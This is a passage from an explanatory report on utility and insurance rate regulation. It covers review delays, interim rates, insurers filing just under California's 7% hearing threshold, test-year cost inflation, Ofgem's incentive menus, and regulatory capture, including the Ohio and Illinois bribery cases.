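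In *Revisions to Department Review of Complete Rate Applications*, insurance commissioner Lara (2024) kept the 60-day review and allowed two 30-day extensions, provided the department explains in writing what is still unresolved. After that, the department must give the insurer its estimate of a lawful rate, and the insurer has 10 days to accept or reject it. If the increase is above 7% and an intervenor has petitioned for a hearing, the intervenor must also agree. If the insurer rejects the estimate, the review continues.

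The new procedure requires the regulator to produce an estimate at the deadline but doesn't force an approval. Rex Frazier, who leads an insurers' trade group, told the Los Angeles Times that the department could "low ball" the estimate. Jamie Court of Consumer Watchdog worried that it would be too generous. The procedure also depended on software that the department was still developing to stop insurers from filing incomplete applications.

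### Charging first and refunding later

Federal law limits the effect of delay by letting a new rate start before the regulator has ruled on it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale electricity rates, can suspend a proposed increase for up to five months. If it hasn't decided by then, the utility may begin charging the new rate, and the commission can later order refunds with interest. The utility then stops losing money because of the delay, but its customers have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime, and some may have moved away before a refund is due.

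Missouri also suspends proposed rates but makes the company wait up to 120 days plus another six months for the decision. Cases there usually take about 11 months, according to *Initial Comments of the Office of the Public Counsel*, a 2016 filing by the state's consumer advocate. The office counted 23 states that allowed refunds in connection with interim rates, shortened timetables or automatic adjustments.

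Automatic adjustments avoid most of the decision time for costs such as fuel. When the price of gas or coal changes, customers' bills change without a rate case. This protects companies from price swings they cannot control, but a utility that passes on every dollar it spends on fuel gains nothing by bargaining harder or running its plants more efficiently. After MidAmerican gave up its fuel adjustment in 1997, it bore the risk of higher fuel prices but could profit from selling spare power when wholesale prices were high. When wholesale prices fell, it asked for a new adjustment, and in 2013 it filed a rate case that raised its base rates by $135 million over three years.

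Some states use formula rates to extend the same treatment to nearly all of a utility's costs. Joskow considers these worse for efficiency than ordinary rate cases. Critics noted in 2013 that Alabama Power, which had such a plan, had not faced a contested rate hearing in 30 years.

### State Farm's emergency increase

Another remedy is an interim rate for a company in trouble, which State Farm requested as an emergency measure in February 2025. Commissioner Lara questioned the company in writing and in two meetings, whose transcripts he published, before he ordered a hearing. He approved an increase 99 days after the request, and it took effect on 1 June. Even California's emergency procedure took almost three times as long as a typical state takes on an ordinary filing.

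To get the emergency rate, State Farm had to meet a lower standard than it would for a final rate. The judge found that it had made a "prima facie showing" of extraordinary financial distress, meaning enough evidence to support the claim unless someone later disproved it. The company also had to obtain the $400 million from its parent and could not start new mass non-renewal programmes for the rest of 2025 (California Department of Insurance, *Commissioner Lara adopts judge's ruling on State Farm emergency rates*, 2025).

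The final order kept the homeowners' interim rate and changed the others. Its terms, and Consumer Watchdog's *State Farm Settlement Saving California Consumers Approximately $530 Million Receives Final Approval*, give these figures:

| Policy | Requested in 2024 | Interim, from June 2025 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 30% | 17% | 17% |
| Renters | 52% | 15% | 15.65% |
| Condominium owners | 36% | 15% | 5.8% |
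| Landlords | 38% | 38% | 32.8% |

A condominium owner whose annual premium was $1,000 before the increase paid $1,150 under the interim rate but should have paid $1,058. State Farm owes that customer $92 for each year at the interim rate, plus 10% interest. Renters paid slightly too little for a year, but State Farm cannot bill them for the difference.

The order contains some evidence that waiting for a full hearing would have been dangerous. The judge noted that State Farm General's capital reserve had been shrinking since 2017 and that in 2025 earlier claims turned out to cost over $800 million more than the company had estimated. The judge found that without $400 million from its parent, the company faced a genuine risk of insolvency. That supports quick action, although the finding is about the parent's money, not the higher rates.

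Interim relief also has drawbacks. Once State Farm was collecting more money, it had less reason to hurry, and the final decision took another 14 months. A rate the company had justified only provisionally became permanent for homeowners, by far its most important customers, through a settlement instead of a full hearing. It could have become permanent after a full hearing too, since the judge found it within the range the evidence supported. Consumer Watchdog values the settlement at $530 million, of which $492 million is the difference between the rates State Farm requested and those it got. Customers saved the $492 million only if the requested rates would otherwise have taken effect in full.

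### The consumer advocates' case for delay

Consumer advocates defend both kinds of delay. Missouri's Public Counsel called regulatory lag perhaps the most necessary part of cost-based regulation. It repeated Kahn's argument about efficiency and added that a utility can limit its losses by choosing when to file, while customers who are paying too much have no such protection. The point is a good one for rates that stay in place a long time. Regulators can open a case themselves but rarely do. Utilities started all 119 rate cases in the survey for 1973 to 1977, and they asked for an increase in every one.

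The Public Counsel also argues that slow cases give outsiders time to find mistakes. In one 2016 case, Empire Electric asked customers to pay for an upgrade that made a power plant burn less fuel. The commission staff's main calculation included the cost of the upgrade but still used the old, higher fuel bill. Staff had separately estimated that the upgrade would save $11 million in fuel and purchased power. Empire proposed a settlement before staff were due to update the figures, and a quick deal could have charged customers for the new equipment without giving them the savings.

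In another case, staff noticed unusually high overtime at Missouri-American Water in October 2015. They learned the following February that about 97,000 water meters had defects and that the company had already replaced some 22,000 of them for $7.1 million. The Public Counsel believes staff would have missed the defects on a faster schedule. But even on the normal schedule, staff learned of them too late to investigate properly, and the commission had to open a separate inquiry. Staff found the defects by asking about the overtime, which they could have done earlier if the company had provided the records with its filing.

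Consumer Watchdog made a similar objection to California's faster reviews. An outside group has 45 days to apply to join a case, and the commissioner has 15 more to answer, so a 60-day review could end on the day the group is admitted. Consumer Watchdog proposed starting the 60 days only after the commissioner had ruled on the application. That would protect the group's chance to examine the filing, but it could add up to two months during which no one else would have to work on it.

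The Public Counsel thought Missouri could shorten its cases by a month or two without weakening scrutiny. Utilities could answer the standard questions when they file, reply to later ones in 10 to 14 days instead of 20, and let outsiders read confidential documents without travelling to the company's offices.

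## How do companies game their filings, and do regulators notice?

Companies game their filings by shaping their timing, size or contents to get a better decision than the facts warrant. Regulators usually notice, but they cannot always stop it, because much of it is legal and some of it looks the same as honest behaviour.

### Staying under 7%

Insurers in California often request rate increases of 6.9%, because a request above 7% would let the public force a hearing. Voice of San Diego, a local news site, counted more than two dozen home insurers that had requested exactly 6.9% within two years. Insurers were already doing this in the early 2000s. Mercury won a 6.9% increase for car insurance in 2001 and asked for up to 6.9% more a month later, according to Insurance Journal's *Mercury Requests Additional Auto Rate Hike* (2001). State Farm asked for 6.9% in January 2002 after getting 6.9%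 the year before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Homeowner Insurers Request Hikes* (2002).

An insurer can get a large increase this way by filing repeatedly. Three increases of 6.9%, for example, compound to 22.2%. In its slides for the *Virtual Investigatory Hearing on Homeowners' Insurance Availability and Affordability* (2020), the California Department of Insurance listed one company's six requests for 6.9% in 23 months, which together would have come to 49.2%. The department wrote in the slide's heading that some insurers file at 6.9% "to avoid public participation", so it knew why they chose that figure.

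Approval times in the slides also give a sense of what insurers gain by splitting their requests. From January 2017 to September 2020, home insurance filings without an intervenor took an average of 160 days to win approval, and the ten with an intervenor took 337. Suppose an insurer with $1 billion in annual premiums wants a 22.2% increase. If it files once and draws an intervenor, it gets the full increase on day 337 if the regulator cuts nothing. If it files three times in a row without a challenge, it gets 6.9% on day 160, 14.3% on day 320 and 22.2% on day 480. By day 480, the single filing has brought in about $87 million extra and the three small ones about $93 million, ignoring the wait for policies to renew. In this example, the insurer loses no money by splitting its request, and nobody can force it into a hearing. It earns even more if its filings overlap, and the company with six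 requests made two of them only two months apart.

The department interprets the 7% limit as a cap on a company's average increase across all its customers, so a filing under the limit can include much larger increases for some of them. In one 6.9% filing by CSAA, northern California's AAA insurer, more than a fifth of customers, about 96,000 households, faced double-digit increases, and rates would have doubled for about 5,300. Harvey Rosenfield, who wrote Proposition 103, told Voice of San Diego that the limit should apply to each customer's increase.

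Insurers continued the practice after California's 2023 reforms. Mercury, CSAA, USAA, Pacific Specialty and California Casualty all filed for 6.9% increases under the new rules (von Kaenel, 2025, *Five insurers test California's new fire insurance rules*). The state approved CSAA's and Mercury's increases, which affect about 1.1 million homeowners (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Farmers, the state's second-largest home insurer, came closer to the threshold when it asked for 6.99% in November 2025. BriefGlance's *California's Insurance Gambit* (2025) reports that Consumer Watchdog objected because some customers' premiums would rise by up to 65%. In May 2026, Farmers Insurance (2026) announced that the state had approved a plan with the same discount for buying home and car insurance together, but an average increase of only 1.5%. The company did not explain the difference. The department can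 evidently approve much less than an insurer asks for even when nobody can demand a hearing. However, Balber's *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* (2026) argues that a new review process will leave the public little say.

Economists usually test for this behaviour by looking for bunching, an excess of cases just below a threshold and a shortage just above it, compared with the smooth pattern they would expect without it. Nobody appears to have published such a study of the 7% line. The closest evidence is a chart in the department's 2020 slides that counts filings by the size of the request, headed with the observation that insurers often ask for less than 7%. The chart clearly shows the habit but doesn't estimate what those insurers would have requested without the rule.

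Customers may not lose from this. CSAA calculated that it could justify 18.5% when it asked for 6.9%, USAA calculated 25% and also asked for 6.9%, and State Farm calculated 18% and asked for 6.7%. If the insurers calculated honestly, the threshold worked as a soft cap, and customers paid less than the cost of their cover for a while. Tammy Nichols Schwartz, a consultant who used to work for the state's insurer of last resort, told Voice of San Diego that insurers exaggerate the numbers to look as if they need much more. A department official said that asking for far less than a company can justify could help a filing move through, but a second official on the same call said the department takes no shortcuts.

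The 7% threshold doesn't stop insurers from raising rates by much more. From January 2023 to February 2025, nine of the ten largest home insurers raised their rates by a cumulative total of between 15.3% (Standard Fire) and 81.5% (Liberty), according to figures published by the California Senate. The tenth, CSAA, raised its rates by 6.9%.

The clearer harm is that the regulator learns less from the size of a request. An insurer that asks for 6.9% might need 6.9%, 10% or 25%. In May 2026, the California Department of Insurance's *California's second largest home insurer joins Sustainable Insurance Strategy* (2026) cited a newspaper's description of requests of about 6.9% as "modest" and a tentative sign of recovery. Cost growth may have slowed, and the 1.5% for Farmers is some evidence of that, but insurers were also asking for 6.9% when the department thought they were avoiding hearings.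 Any sharp cutoff, including the computing thresholds in AI laws, could hide information in this way.

### Spending more in the year that counts

A utility can influence the costs in its test year, and an extra dollar of expense in that year can bring the company an extra dollar of revenue every year until the next rate case.

Chakravarthy, McDermott and White (2021), in *Are Regulators Effective at Unraveling Accounting Manipulation?*, examined US electric utilities from 1990 to 2011 and found that operating expenses rose unexpectedly during rate reviews. Cash spending made up 89% of the increase. The rest was accruals, which are expenses that a company records in a different period from the one in which it pays, often using its own estimates.

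A company can change an estimate more easily than it can spend money, but cash spending has invoices behind it, and an auditor who checks them will find nothing false. Chakravarthy and colleagues think the pattern reflects some mix of two tactics. A utility may change what it does, for example by repairing lines this year instead of next year. It may also present a real one-off cost, such as storm damage, as a permanent one. In either case the commission has to judge whether the expense will recur, which is harder than checking whether the company paid it.

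Commissions are fairly good at keeping abnormal expenses out of the revenue they allow. On average, they allowed 17 cents of each abnormal dollar of cash expense into the utility's future annual revenue. Inexperienced regulators allowed 41 cents, while experienced ones allowed no statistically significant amount. Politically appointed regulators allowed 24 cents and elected ones no statistically significant amount, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The study is therefore much better evidence that experience matters than that elections do.

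Even 17 cents adds up, because the utility collects it every year. Suppose a utility moves $10 million of repairs from next year into the test year, which the commission uses to set rates. It would have spent the money anyway, so the move costs it almost nothing. If the commission lets 17 cents on the dollar into rates, the utility collects an extra $1.7 million a year, or $8.5 million over five years. At 41 cents, it collects $20.5 million over five years, about twice the cost of the repairs. A drawback of long-lived rates is that they give a utility more reason to inflate the test year.

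Accounting estimates also matter, though less. Electric utilities appear to choose accounting methods that lower their reported profits just before and during rate requests, which makes the existing rate look too low. Hughes, Johnston and colleagues (2012), in *Rate regulation of U.S. electric utilities*, found that rate regulation generally seems to deter companies from managing their reported earnings, and that deregulation increases the potential for it. But when a utility wanted higher rates, accounting rules left its managers enough room to push reported earnings down.

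These findings are consistent because a utility gains little from reporting low profits in an ordinary year, but a good deal in a year when the commission is resetting its rates. They also suggest that a commission should look hardest at changes from the company's earlier years, since a utility with a long record cannot easily make every year look like the test year.

Insurers have a version of this problem with loss reserves, the amounts they set aside for claims they have not finished paying. A reserve depends on the insurer's own estimate, and a higher estimate supports a higher rate, as a higher loss development factor did in the earlier insurance example. But a large reserve also makes the insurer look financially weaker, so a company in trouble has a reason to set its reserve too low.

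In 2025, it came to light that State Farm General had underestimated its earlier claims, whereas an insurer padding its rates would want to overestimate them. When an insurer raises its reserves during a rate case, an outsider cannot immediately tell whether it is correcting a mistake or strengthening its case for higher rates. Later payments help settle the question. Insurers' annual statements show how earlier estimates changed as claims were paid, so a regulator can check whether a company regularly sets aside too much.

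### Asking for more than the company needs

The simplest way to game a filing is to ask for too much and let the regulator cut it. The best evidence on insurers is Oh and colleagues' comparison of profits in strict and lenient states, which suggests that this is less common than critics suppose. As another check, the 2022 draft of *Pricing of Climate Risk Insurance* replaced each insurer's own target with one predicted from its past losses. This and two other measures of strictness had an average correlation of 0.84 with the original measure, so the ranking of states was not a result of the insurers' own targets.

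They also give a theoretical reason for restraint. An insurer has less to gain from inflating its target if it expects the regulator to penalise companies that earn large margins. But most of these tests rely on differences in padding between states, so they would miss it if every insurer inflated its target by the same proportion everywhere.

Another approach is to compare what companies request with what regulators approve. The Insurance Research Council's *Rate Regulation in Homeowners Insurance* (2025) reports that the share of US home insurance filings in which insurers received less than they requested rose from 22% in 2010 to 33% in 2024, and the average shortfall rose from 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points. The council blames slow and cumbersome regulation, but another possible explanation is that insurers now ask for more.

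California fully approved most of the rate increases that home insurers requested between January 2021 and February 2024. Consumer Watchdog (2024) counted 153 requests, of which the state approved 92 in full and reduced 34, while insurers withdrew the other 27. The average request was 14.2% and the average approval 13%.

Filings that the group itself challenged did worse. From 2019 to 2023 it completed 33 challenges to proposed rate changes, and 19 of them ended with a smaller increase, by between 0.6 and 21.6 points, according to Consumer Watchdog. Companies withdrew seven more. InsuranceNewsNet's *Consumer Watchdog Saves Policyholders $884.8 Million on Year-End Insurance Rate Increases* lists some of the results:

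| Filing | Requested | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| GEICO, car | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Allstate, car | 35% | 30% |
| State Farm, car | 24.6% | 21% |
| State Farm, rental homes | 20% | 11.43% |
| Pacific Specialty | 6.9% | 3% |

Consumer Watchdog says these insurers had overstated projected losses and inflation. It may be right, but it chooses which filings to challenge, presumably those it expects to win. An insurer may also accept a smaller increase to avoid months of delay, even if its original figures were sound. Requests for 6.9% can also end in smaller increases, as happened with Pacific Specialty and Farmers.

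British figures for utilities are similarly hard to interpret. Every few years Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, decides how much each network company may spend. In the latest decision for local electricity networks, the companies asked for £25.2 billion and Ofgem allowed £22.2 billion, 11.8% less, according to figures Grimwood published in the trade magazine Utility Week. The cuts ranged from 6.2% to 15.4%. Ofgem's draft had allowed only £20.9 billion, so the companies won back £1.3 billion in the final decision. If companies expect a deep first cut, they have a reason to pad their requests, which in turn gives the regulator a reason to cut.

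Comparing a company's forecast with what it later spends is more informative. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) did this for the price controls that began in 2013 and 2015, using companies' updated figures from 2016–17. Forecasts were systematically higher than expected spending, by 1% to 23% depending on the group of companies. Ofgem thought some of the gap could come from real savings and some from forecasts that the companies had never believed.

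### A menu that separates cheap firms from expensive ones

Economists have proposed giving companies a reason to be honest by letting them choose from a menu of deals. Suppose a firm's cost of providing a service is either 80 or 100. The firm knows which, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. If the regulator asks, a firm with a cost of 80 has a reason to answer 100. So the regulator instead offers a choice: it either pays a fixed price of 90 and lets the firm keep whatever it doesn't spend, or repays the firm's actual cost.

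A firm with a cost of 80 earns 10 from the fixed price of 90 and nothing from having its costs repaid, so it takes the fixed price. A firm with a cost of 100 would lose 10 on the fixed price, so it takes repayment. The regulator can therefore infer from a firm's choice whether its costs are high or low.

The next table compares the menu with simpler rules, assuming that a low-cost firm lets its cost rise to 95 if the regulator repays all of it.

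| Rule | Customers pay the low-cost firm | Customers pay the high-cost firm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 100 for everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Repayment for everyone | 95 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Choice of a fixed price of 90 or repayment | 90 | 100 | 95 |

The low-cost firm still makes a profit of 10, which customers pay to get it to reveal that its costs are low. This is worthwhile only if the firm would otherwise waste enough money. If its cost rose to just 85 under repayment, repaying everyone would cost an average of 92.5, which is less than the menu costs. The regulator also needs a reasonable idea of the possible costs. If it offered a fixed price of 105, both firms would take it and the regulator would learn nothing. And repayment works only if the regulator can check what the firm spent and whether it needed to spend it, which raises the test-year problem again.

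### Why Britain replaced its menu

Ofgem's version, the Information Quality Incentive, offered many options instead of two. Ofgem estimated what a network company needed to spend and compared that with the company's forecast. A company whose forecast matched Ofgem's estimate got a bonus and kept half of any savings. A company that forecast 40% more got a somewhat larger allowance but paid a penalty and kept only 40% of savings.

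The table shows a company's total reward or loss, in millions of pounds, under the version for transmission networks when Ofgem's estimate was £100 million.

| Actual spending | Forecast of £100m | Forecast of £120m | Forecast of £140m |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100m | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| £120m | −7.5 | −7.0 | −7.5 |
| £140m | −17.5 | −16.0 | −15.5 |

In each row, the company does best if its forecast matches what it will spend. A company that expects to spend £120 million loses £7 million if it forecasts that amount and £7.5 million if it forecasts either £100 million or £140 million.

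But these differences are small. In Ofgem's example from gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and then spent £85 million received £12.1 million, £0.3 million less than if its forecast had been exact.

The bigger weakness is that a forecast might influence Ofgem's own estimate. Suppose a company expects to spend £100 million and forecasts £105 million. If Ofgem's estimate stays at £100 million, the company loses about £30,000 compared with an honest forecast. If the forecast helps persuade Ofgem to raise its estimate to £105 million, the company gains about £2.6 million. Exaggerating is worth trying if it has a little over a 1% chance of working. A menu like this works only if the regulator can estimate costs without relying on the company. A regulator that could do that well would have less need for a menu.

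In 2018 Ofgem considered several alternatives. One was to strengthen the existing menu, so that the company in the gas example would lose £2 million instead of £0.3 million. Ofgem worried that companies would then face a severe penalty for even a small disagreement with its estimate, which would be unfair if the estimate was wrong. Another was the approach of Ofwat, the water regulator, under which a company that forecast 10% above the regulator's figure would keep only 40% of any savings and bear 60% of any overspending. Ofgem worried that a company might not submit a low forecast if it thought the regulator would use it to set a lower allowance.

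The option closest to the one Ofgem adopted relies less on forecasts. It lets a company keep a larger share of savings on costs that the regulator can check independently, for example against past spending or other companies. In Ofgem's illustration, a company plans to spend 600 on things the regulator can check and 400 on things it cannot. The company keeps 50% of savings on the first part and nothing on the second, an average of 30%. It then gains little by exaggerating costs the regulator cannot check, but it also gains little by reducing them.

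The consultancy Oxera (2020) reports that Ofgem proposed to set the share for local electricity networks based on its confidence in the cost estimates, and to add a Business Plan Incentive that rewards high-quality, ambitious plans. Ofgem later kept the share at 39% for gas transmission and 50% for gas distribution (Oxera, 2025). Ofgem can compare Britain's several gas distributors with each other but has no domestic comparison for the single transmission company, which would justify the lower share for transmission.

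Companies disliked the new incentive. Utility Week reported that Northern Gas Networks called the assessment of ambition "highly subjective". The company warned that Ofgem might penalise it for proposing something ambitious that was then rejected, while a cautious plan would bring neither penalty nor reward. SP Energy Networks thought the old menu was flawed but better than its replacement. Network companies had done well under the menu, so their preference for it is weak evidence that it worked. But Maxine Frerk, a former Ofgem partner, told Utility Week that she was not sure Ofgem had "quite got that right".

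## Do companies capture the regulators who set their rates?

Companies sometimes capture the regulators who set their rates. Commissions have allowed utilities generous returns for decades, and utilities in Ohio and Illinois used bribery to get laws that favoured them. But insurance commissioners have also held rates down to please voters, and some apparent favouritism towards companies probably arises because regulators know less than the companies do.

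### Why capture can go either way

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, rules that hamper substitute products, and help with fixing prices. He thought most industries would rather have barriers than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. A small group can win these favours because each member has a lot at stake. If a rule costs ten million households a dollar each and earns one company $10 million, the company will hire lobbyists and the households will probably not notice.

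Carrigan and Coglianese write in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article made "regulatory capture" famous, although he never used the phrase in it. A critic in ProMarket complains that the best-known sentence in Stigler's article claims too much. Stigler allowed exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them rare.

Stigler's own evidence was more balanced than his thesis: railways influenced truck weight limits, but so did farmers and the people who paid for the roads. In the early 1930s, railways wanted states to set low limits because trucks were taking their business. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where railway journeys were longer and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel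 trucks.

In 1976 Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built a general theory from this kind of bargain. In his model, a regulator wants as much political support as possible. A higher price increases the company's profit, which wins support from the company, and loses support from customers. The regulator therefore maximises M(p, π), where p is the price, π is the profit that the price produces, and support M falls with p and rises with π. The best price for the regulator satisfies

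support lost from a slightly higher price = support gained from the extra profit it brings

At the price a monopolist would choose, a small cut barely reduces the company's profit but pleases customers, so the regulator has a reason to cut. Once the price is so low that the company makes no profit, a small increase may gain the regulator more support from the company than it loses among customers. The regulator usually sets a price between these two, closer to the one favored by whichever side offers more support.

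The theory also predicts that regulators will spread the effect of a cost change between customers and companies. Suppose a price of 100 exactly covers a company's costs, including a fair return, and then costs rise or fall by 10. Customers want the price to fall with costs but not rise with them, and the company wants the opposite. Assume that each side's anger grows with the square of the gap between the actual price and the one it wants, and that the regulator picks the price that causes the least total anger.

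| Whose anger counts for more | Price when costs rise to 110 | Price when costs fall to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's, three times as much | 107.5 | 97.5 |
| Neither | 105 | 95 |
| Customers', three times as much | 102.5 | 92.5 |

In every row, the company loses money when its costs rise and makes extra money when they fall. So a low rate after a run of rising costs does not prove that voters control the regulator, and a high rate after costs fall does not prove that the company controls it.

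This flexibility is also the theory's weakness, because almost any price fits some combination of weights. The useful tests check whether decisions change when the regulator's incentives change, for example because of an approaching election or the prospect of a job.

Peltzman has since restated Stigler's view in less absolute terms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman accepts that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still protect established companies. His example is the US requirement that drug companies prove a new drug safe and effective, because a large company can afford to meet it much more easily than a small one.

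### Utility returns that lagged behind interest rates

Interest rates fell for most of the four decades after 1980, which should have lowered the return that utilities' shareholders required. *Regulated equity returns* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2019) compared the returns on equity that regulators allowed in 1,596 US electric rate cases from 1980 to 2018 with the yield on ten-year Treasury notes, which carry almost no risk. The average gap grew from 2.77 percentage points in 1980 to 6.68 in 2018. Treasury yields fell from over 11% to about 3% over that period, while allowed returns fell from roughly 14% to just under 10%, so customers got a little more than half the benefit of cheaper capital.

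A growing gap would be justified if utility shares had become riskier, so Rode and Fischbeck checked the three ways this could happen in the capital asset pricing model, which many regulators say they use. They found that all three had changed in ways that should have narrowed the gap. More debt makes shares riskier, but the average utility's debt fell from $1.74 to $1.05 for each dollar of equity. The underlying business also became less sensitive to swings in the stock market, and the extra return that investors had historically earned from shares in general declined.

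Peltzman's theory can explain this pattern, because in it the regulator splits the savings from cheaper capital between customers and shareholders. It also fits Eastman's finding that after 1979, when interest rates were climbing, regulators allowed lower returns than stock investors required. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find limited evidence that commissions approve more generous returns when wholesale energy is cheap, which is when customers are least likely to notice.

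Utilities can also benefit without influencing anyone, because they mostly choose when to file rate cases. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that utilities waited longer between cases when their existing return was favourable than when it wasn't. As a result, allowed returns adjusted faster to rises in interest rates than to falls.

Rode and Fischbeck doubt that capture explains the puzzle. Outside parties contest most rate cases, and the ratio of the approved return to the requested return stayed within a few percent over 38 years, though regulators became somewhat more generous towards the end. The ratio is weak evidence against capture, because the companies choose what to request. If a utility always asks for 10.5% and its commission always allows 10%, the ratio never changes, but the gap between the allowed return and interest rates widens whenever rates fall.

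They also compared settled cases with cases that went to a full decision. The table gives the average gap between the allowed return and the Treasury yield, in percentage points.

| | Appointed commissions | Elected commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Settled cases | 6.12 | 6.97 |
| Fully litigated cases | 4.60 | 4.88 |

Settling appears expensive for customers, but Rode and Fischbeck estimated the effect at only about 0.08 points after accounting for financial conditions. Most of the raw difference probably reflects when the parties settled, since the gap was much larger in later years. Elected commissions allowed slightly more than appointed ones in this table, contrary to the usual expectation, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

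### Bribery in Ohio and Illinois

In 2019 Ohio's legislature passed House Bill 6, which would have charged customers more than $1 billion, mostly to subsidize two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy. The company and its subsidiary gave about $60 million to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House. A jury convicted Householder of racketeering conspiracy in 2023, a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. In 2021 the legislature repealed the nuclear subsidy and FirstEnergy accepted a $230 million penalty.

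In its agreement with federal prosecutors, FirstEnergy also admitted paying $4.3 million to Sam Randazzo shortly before he became chair of Ohio's utility commission. The company wanted more regulatory lag, among other things. Its Ohio utilities had to file a rate case in 2024, and executives feared it would reduce their revenue. In November 2019 the commission dropped the requirement. Prosecutors charged Randazzo in 2023. He denied the charges and died in 2024, before his trial. In November 2025 the commission ordered FirstEnergy's utilities to pay about $250 million in refunds and penalties.

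Commonwealth Edison, the electric utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, agreed in 2020 to pay a $200 million fine and admitted that from 2011 to 2019 it had arranged jobs, contracts and payments for associates of Michael Madigan, the speaker of the Illinois House, to influence him on legislation. One of the laws it wanted, passed in 2011, gave it a formula rate that updated its revenue every year. When the state commission interpreted that law in a way that cut the company's revenue, the legislature overruled the commission in 2013. Juries convicted the company's former chief executive and three others who had worked for it as lobbyists or consultants in 2023, and Madigan in 2025. A judge sentenced Madigan to seven and a half years in prison.

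In both states, the companies concentrated on legislators. FirstEnergy spent roughly 14 times as much on Householder's group as on Randazzo. That makes sense because a commission has to apply whatever law the legislature passes, so Illinois's commissioners could not protect customers by being strict. The cases prove that utilities have bought influence, but they don't show how often, because prosecutors bring cases only when they find evidence.

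### Commissioners who later join the industry

A regulator may also favour companies in the hope of working for them later. The Center for Public Integrity found that half of the 109 state insurance commissioners who left office in a ten-year period went to work for the industry, while two moved into consumer advocacy (Insurance Business, *When the insurance commissioner’s door revolves towards the industry*).

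Tenekedjieva (2021), in *The Revolving Door and Insurance Solvency Regulation*, tested whether commissioners who later work in insurance behave differently in office. Of the 271 commissioners she tracked from 2000 to 2018, 38% later worked in the industry. She looked at financial exams, in which auditors check whether an insurer's accounts are accurate and whether it can pay its claims. Commissioners have a lot of freedom over these exams, which take eight months on average and can cost an insurer millions of dollars.

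Commissioners who later joined the insurance industry ordered 9% fewer exams per year in office. Their exams were 7% less likely to make the insurer correct its accounts, and the difference was larger for big insurers, which are the most likely future employers. They were also 13.6% less likely to order an early exam when an insurer got into trouble, which counts against the innocent explanation that they knew the business well enough to examine only the companies that needed it. They didn't make up for their leniency on exams with other penalties.

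The best evidence about motive comes from cooling-off laws, which bar officials from certain private jobs for a period after they leave office. States changed these laws 14 times between 2000 and 2017. After a law became stricter, commissioners who later joined the industry examined insurers more often and demanded more corrections. This suggests that their leniency came at least partly from their job prospects, not from temperament alone.

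Tenekedjieva finds that state insurance commissioners who later join the industry are more lenient in office. She estimates that customers may overpay by up to $27 billion a year as a result, though this is a rough figure based on the corrections that stricter commissioners might have demanded. Other researchers found that Federal Reserve employees and securities lawyers who later left for the industry were stricter in office, perhaps because strictness showed employers their skill. Tenekedjieva suggests that state regulators are more prone to leniency than federal ones.

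Her study covers solvency. The main evidence on rates is a 2007 study by Martin Grace and Richard Phillips of car insurance premiums from 1985 to 2002. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, quotes their conclusion that regulators who later joined the industry "appear mildly lenient" on rates. Commissioners who went on to seek higher office were even more lenient, which Grace and Phillips attributed to the hope that insurers would support their future campaigns. Ambition for office therefore does not always make a commissioner side with voters.

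### What elections do

In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate argue that elected regulators should favour consumers more than appointed ones do. When a governor appoints the regulator, voters judge the governor on schools, taxes and crime, and few of them vote on electricity prices. The governor can then please the utility, which cares mostly about prices, without losing many votes. When voters choose the regulator directly, prices are the main issue and a candidate gains by promising to keep them low. Besley and Coate compared US states over time and found that those with elected regulators were more favourable to consumers.

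States that elect regulators may also differ in other ways that affect prices. Guerriero (2006), in *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies*, tried to account for this and got a more mixed result. Rode and Fischbeck found that elected commissions did not allow lower returns, but this is compatible with lower prices because the return on equity is only one part of the price. They also warn that low prices can worry investors, who then demand a higher return, so customers may lose part of their savings.

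Eleven states elect their insurance commissioners, according to Kiplinger's *Who Signs Off on Your Insurance Premium Hikes?*. They include California and North Carolina, which are in the group where Oh, Sen and Tenekedjieva found that home insurers' rates fell furthest short of those the insurers had calculated. Virginia and South Carolina, in the most lenient group, do not elect theirs. Of the eleven states that require prior approval for home insurance, four elect the commissioner, compared with seven of the other 39. With so few states, this is only a hint that elections lead to stricter control of rates.

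Long-term care insurance is a much better test. It pays for nursing homes and help at home, often decades after the customer buys it. Many insurers charged too little at first and later asked every state for increases. Liu and Liu (2024), in *The Effect of Political Frictions on the Pricing and Supply of Insurance*, compared requests that the same insurer made at the same time for the same policy in different states, so differences in the insurer's costs or its actuaries' methods can't easily explain the results. Regulators were 13% more likely to approve a request after an election year, and approved 4% more of the requested amount. The most likely reason is that politicians prefer unpopular increases to come after the vote.

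The working paper *The Effect of Political Frictions on Long-term Care Insurance* (Liu and Liu, 2020) found that insurers that received one standard deviation less of their requested rate increase were 20% more likely to leave the market the next year. By the time of the paper, the number of companies selling these policies had fallen from over 100 to just over 30. The paper also found that a regulator's party and campaign funding affected price changes, and that companies in states with more political pressure earned about half the profits of others.

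The timing of approvals and the insurers' exits support Peltzman over Stigler. They also suggest that a regulator who sides with voters may not serve the public. Existing policyholders gain when a rate increase is delayed, but later buyers have fewer insurers to choose from, and most of them don't yet know that the decision affects them.

### Captured or just outmatched?

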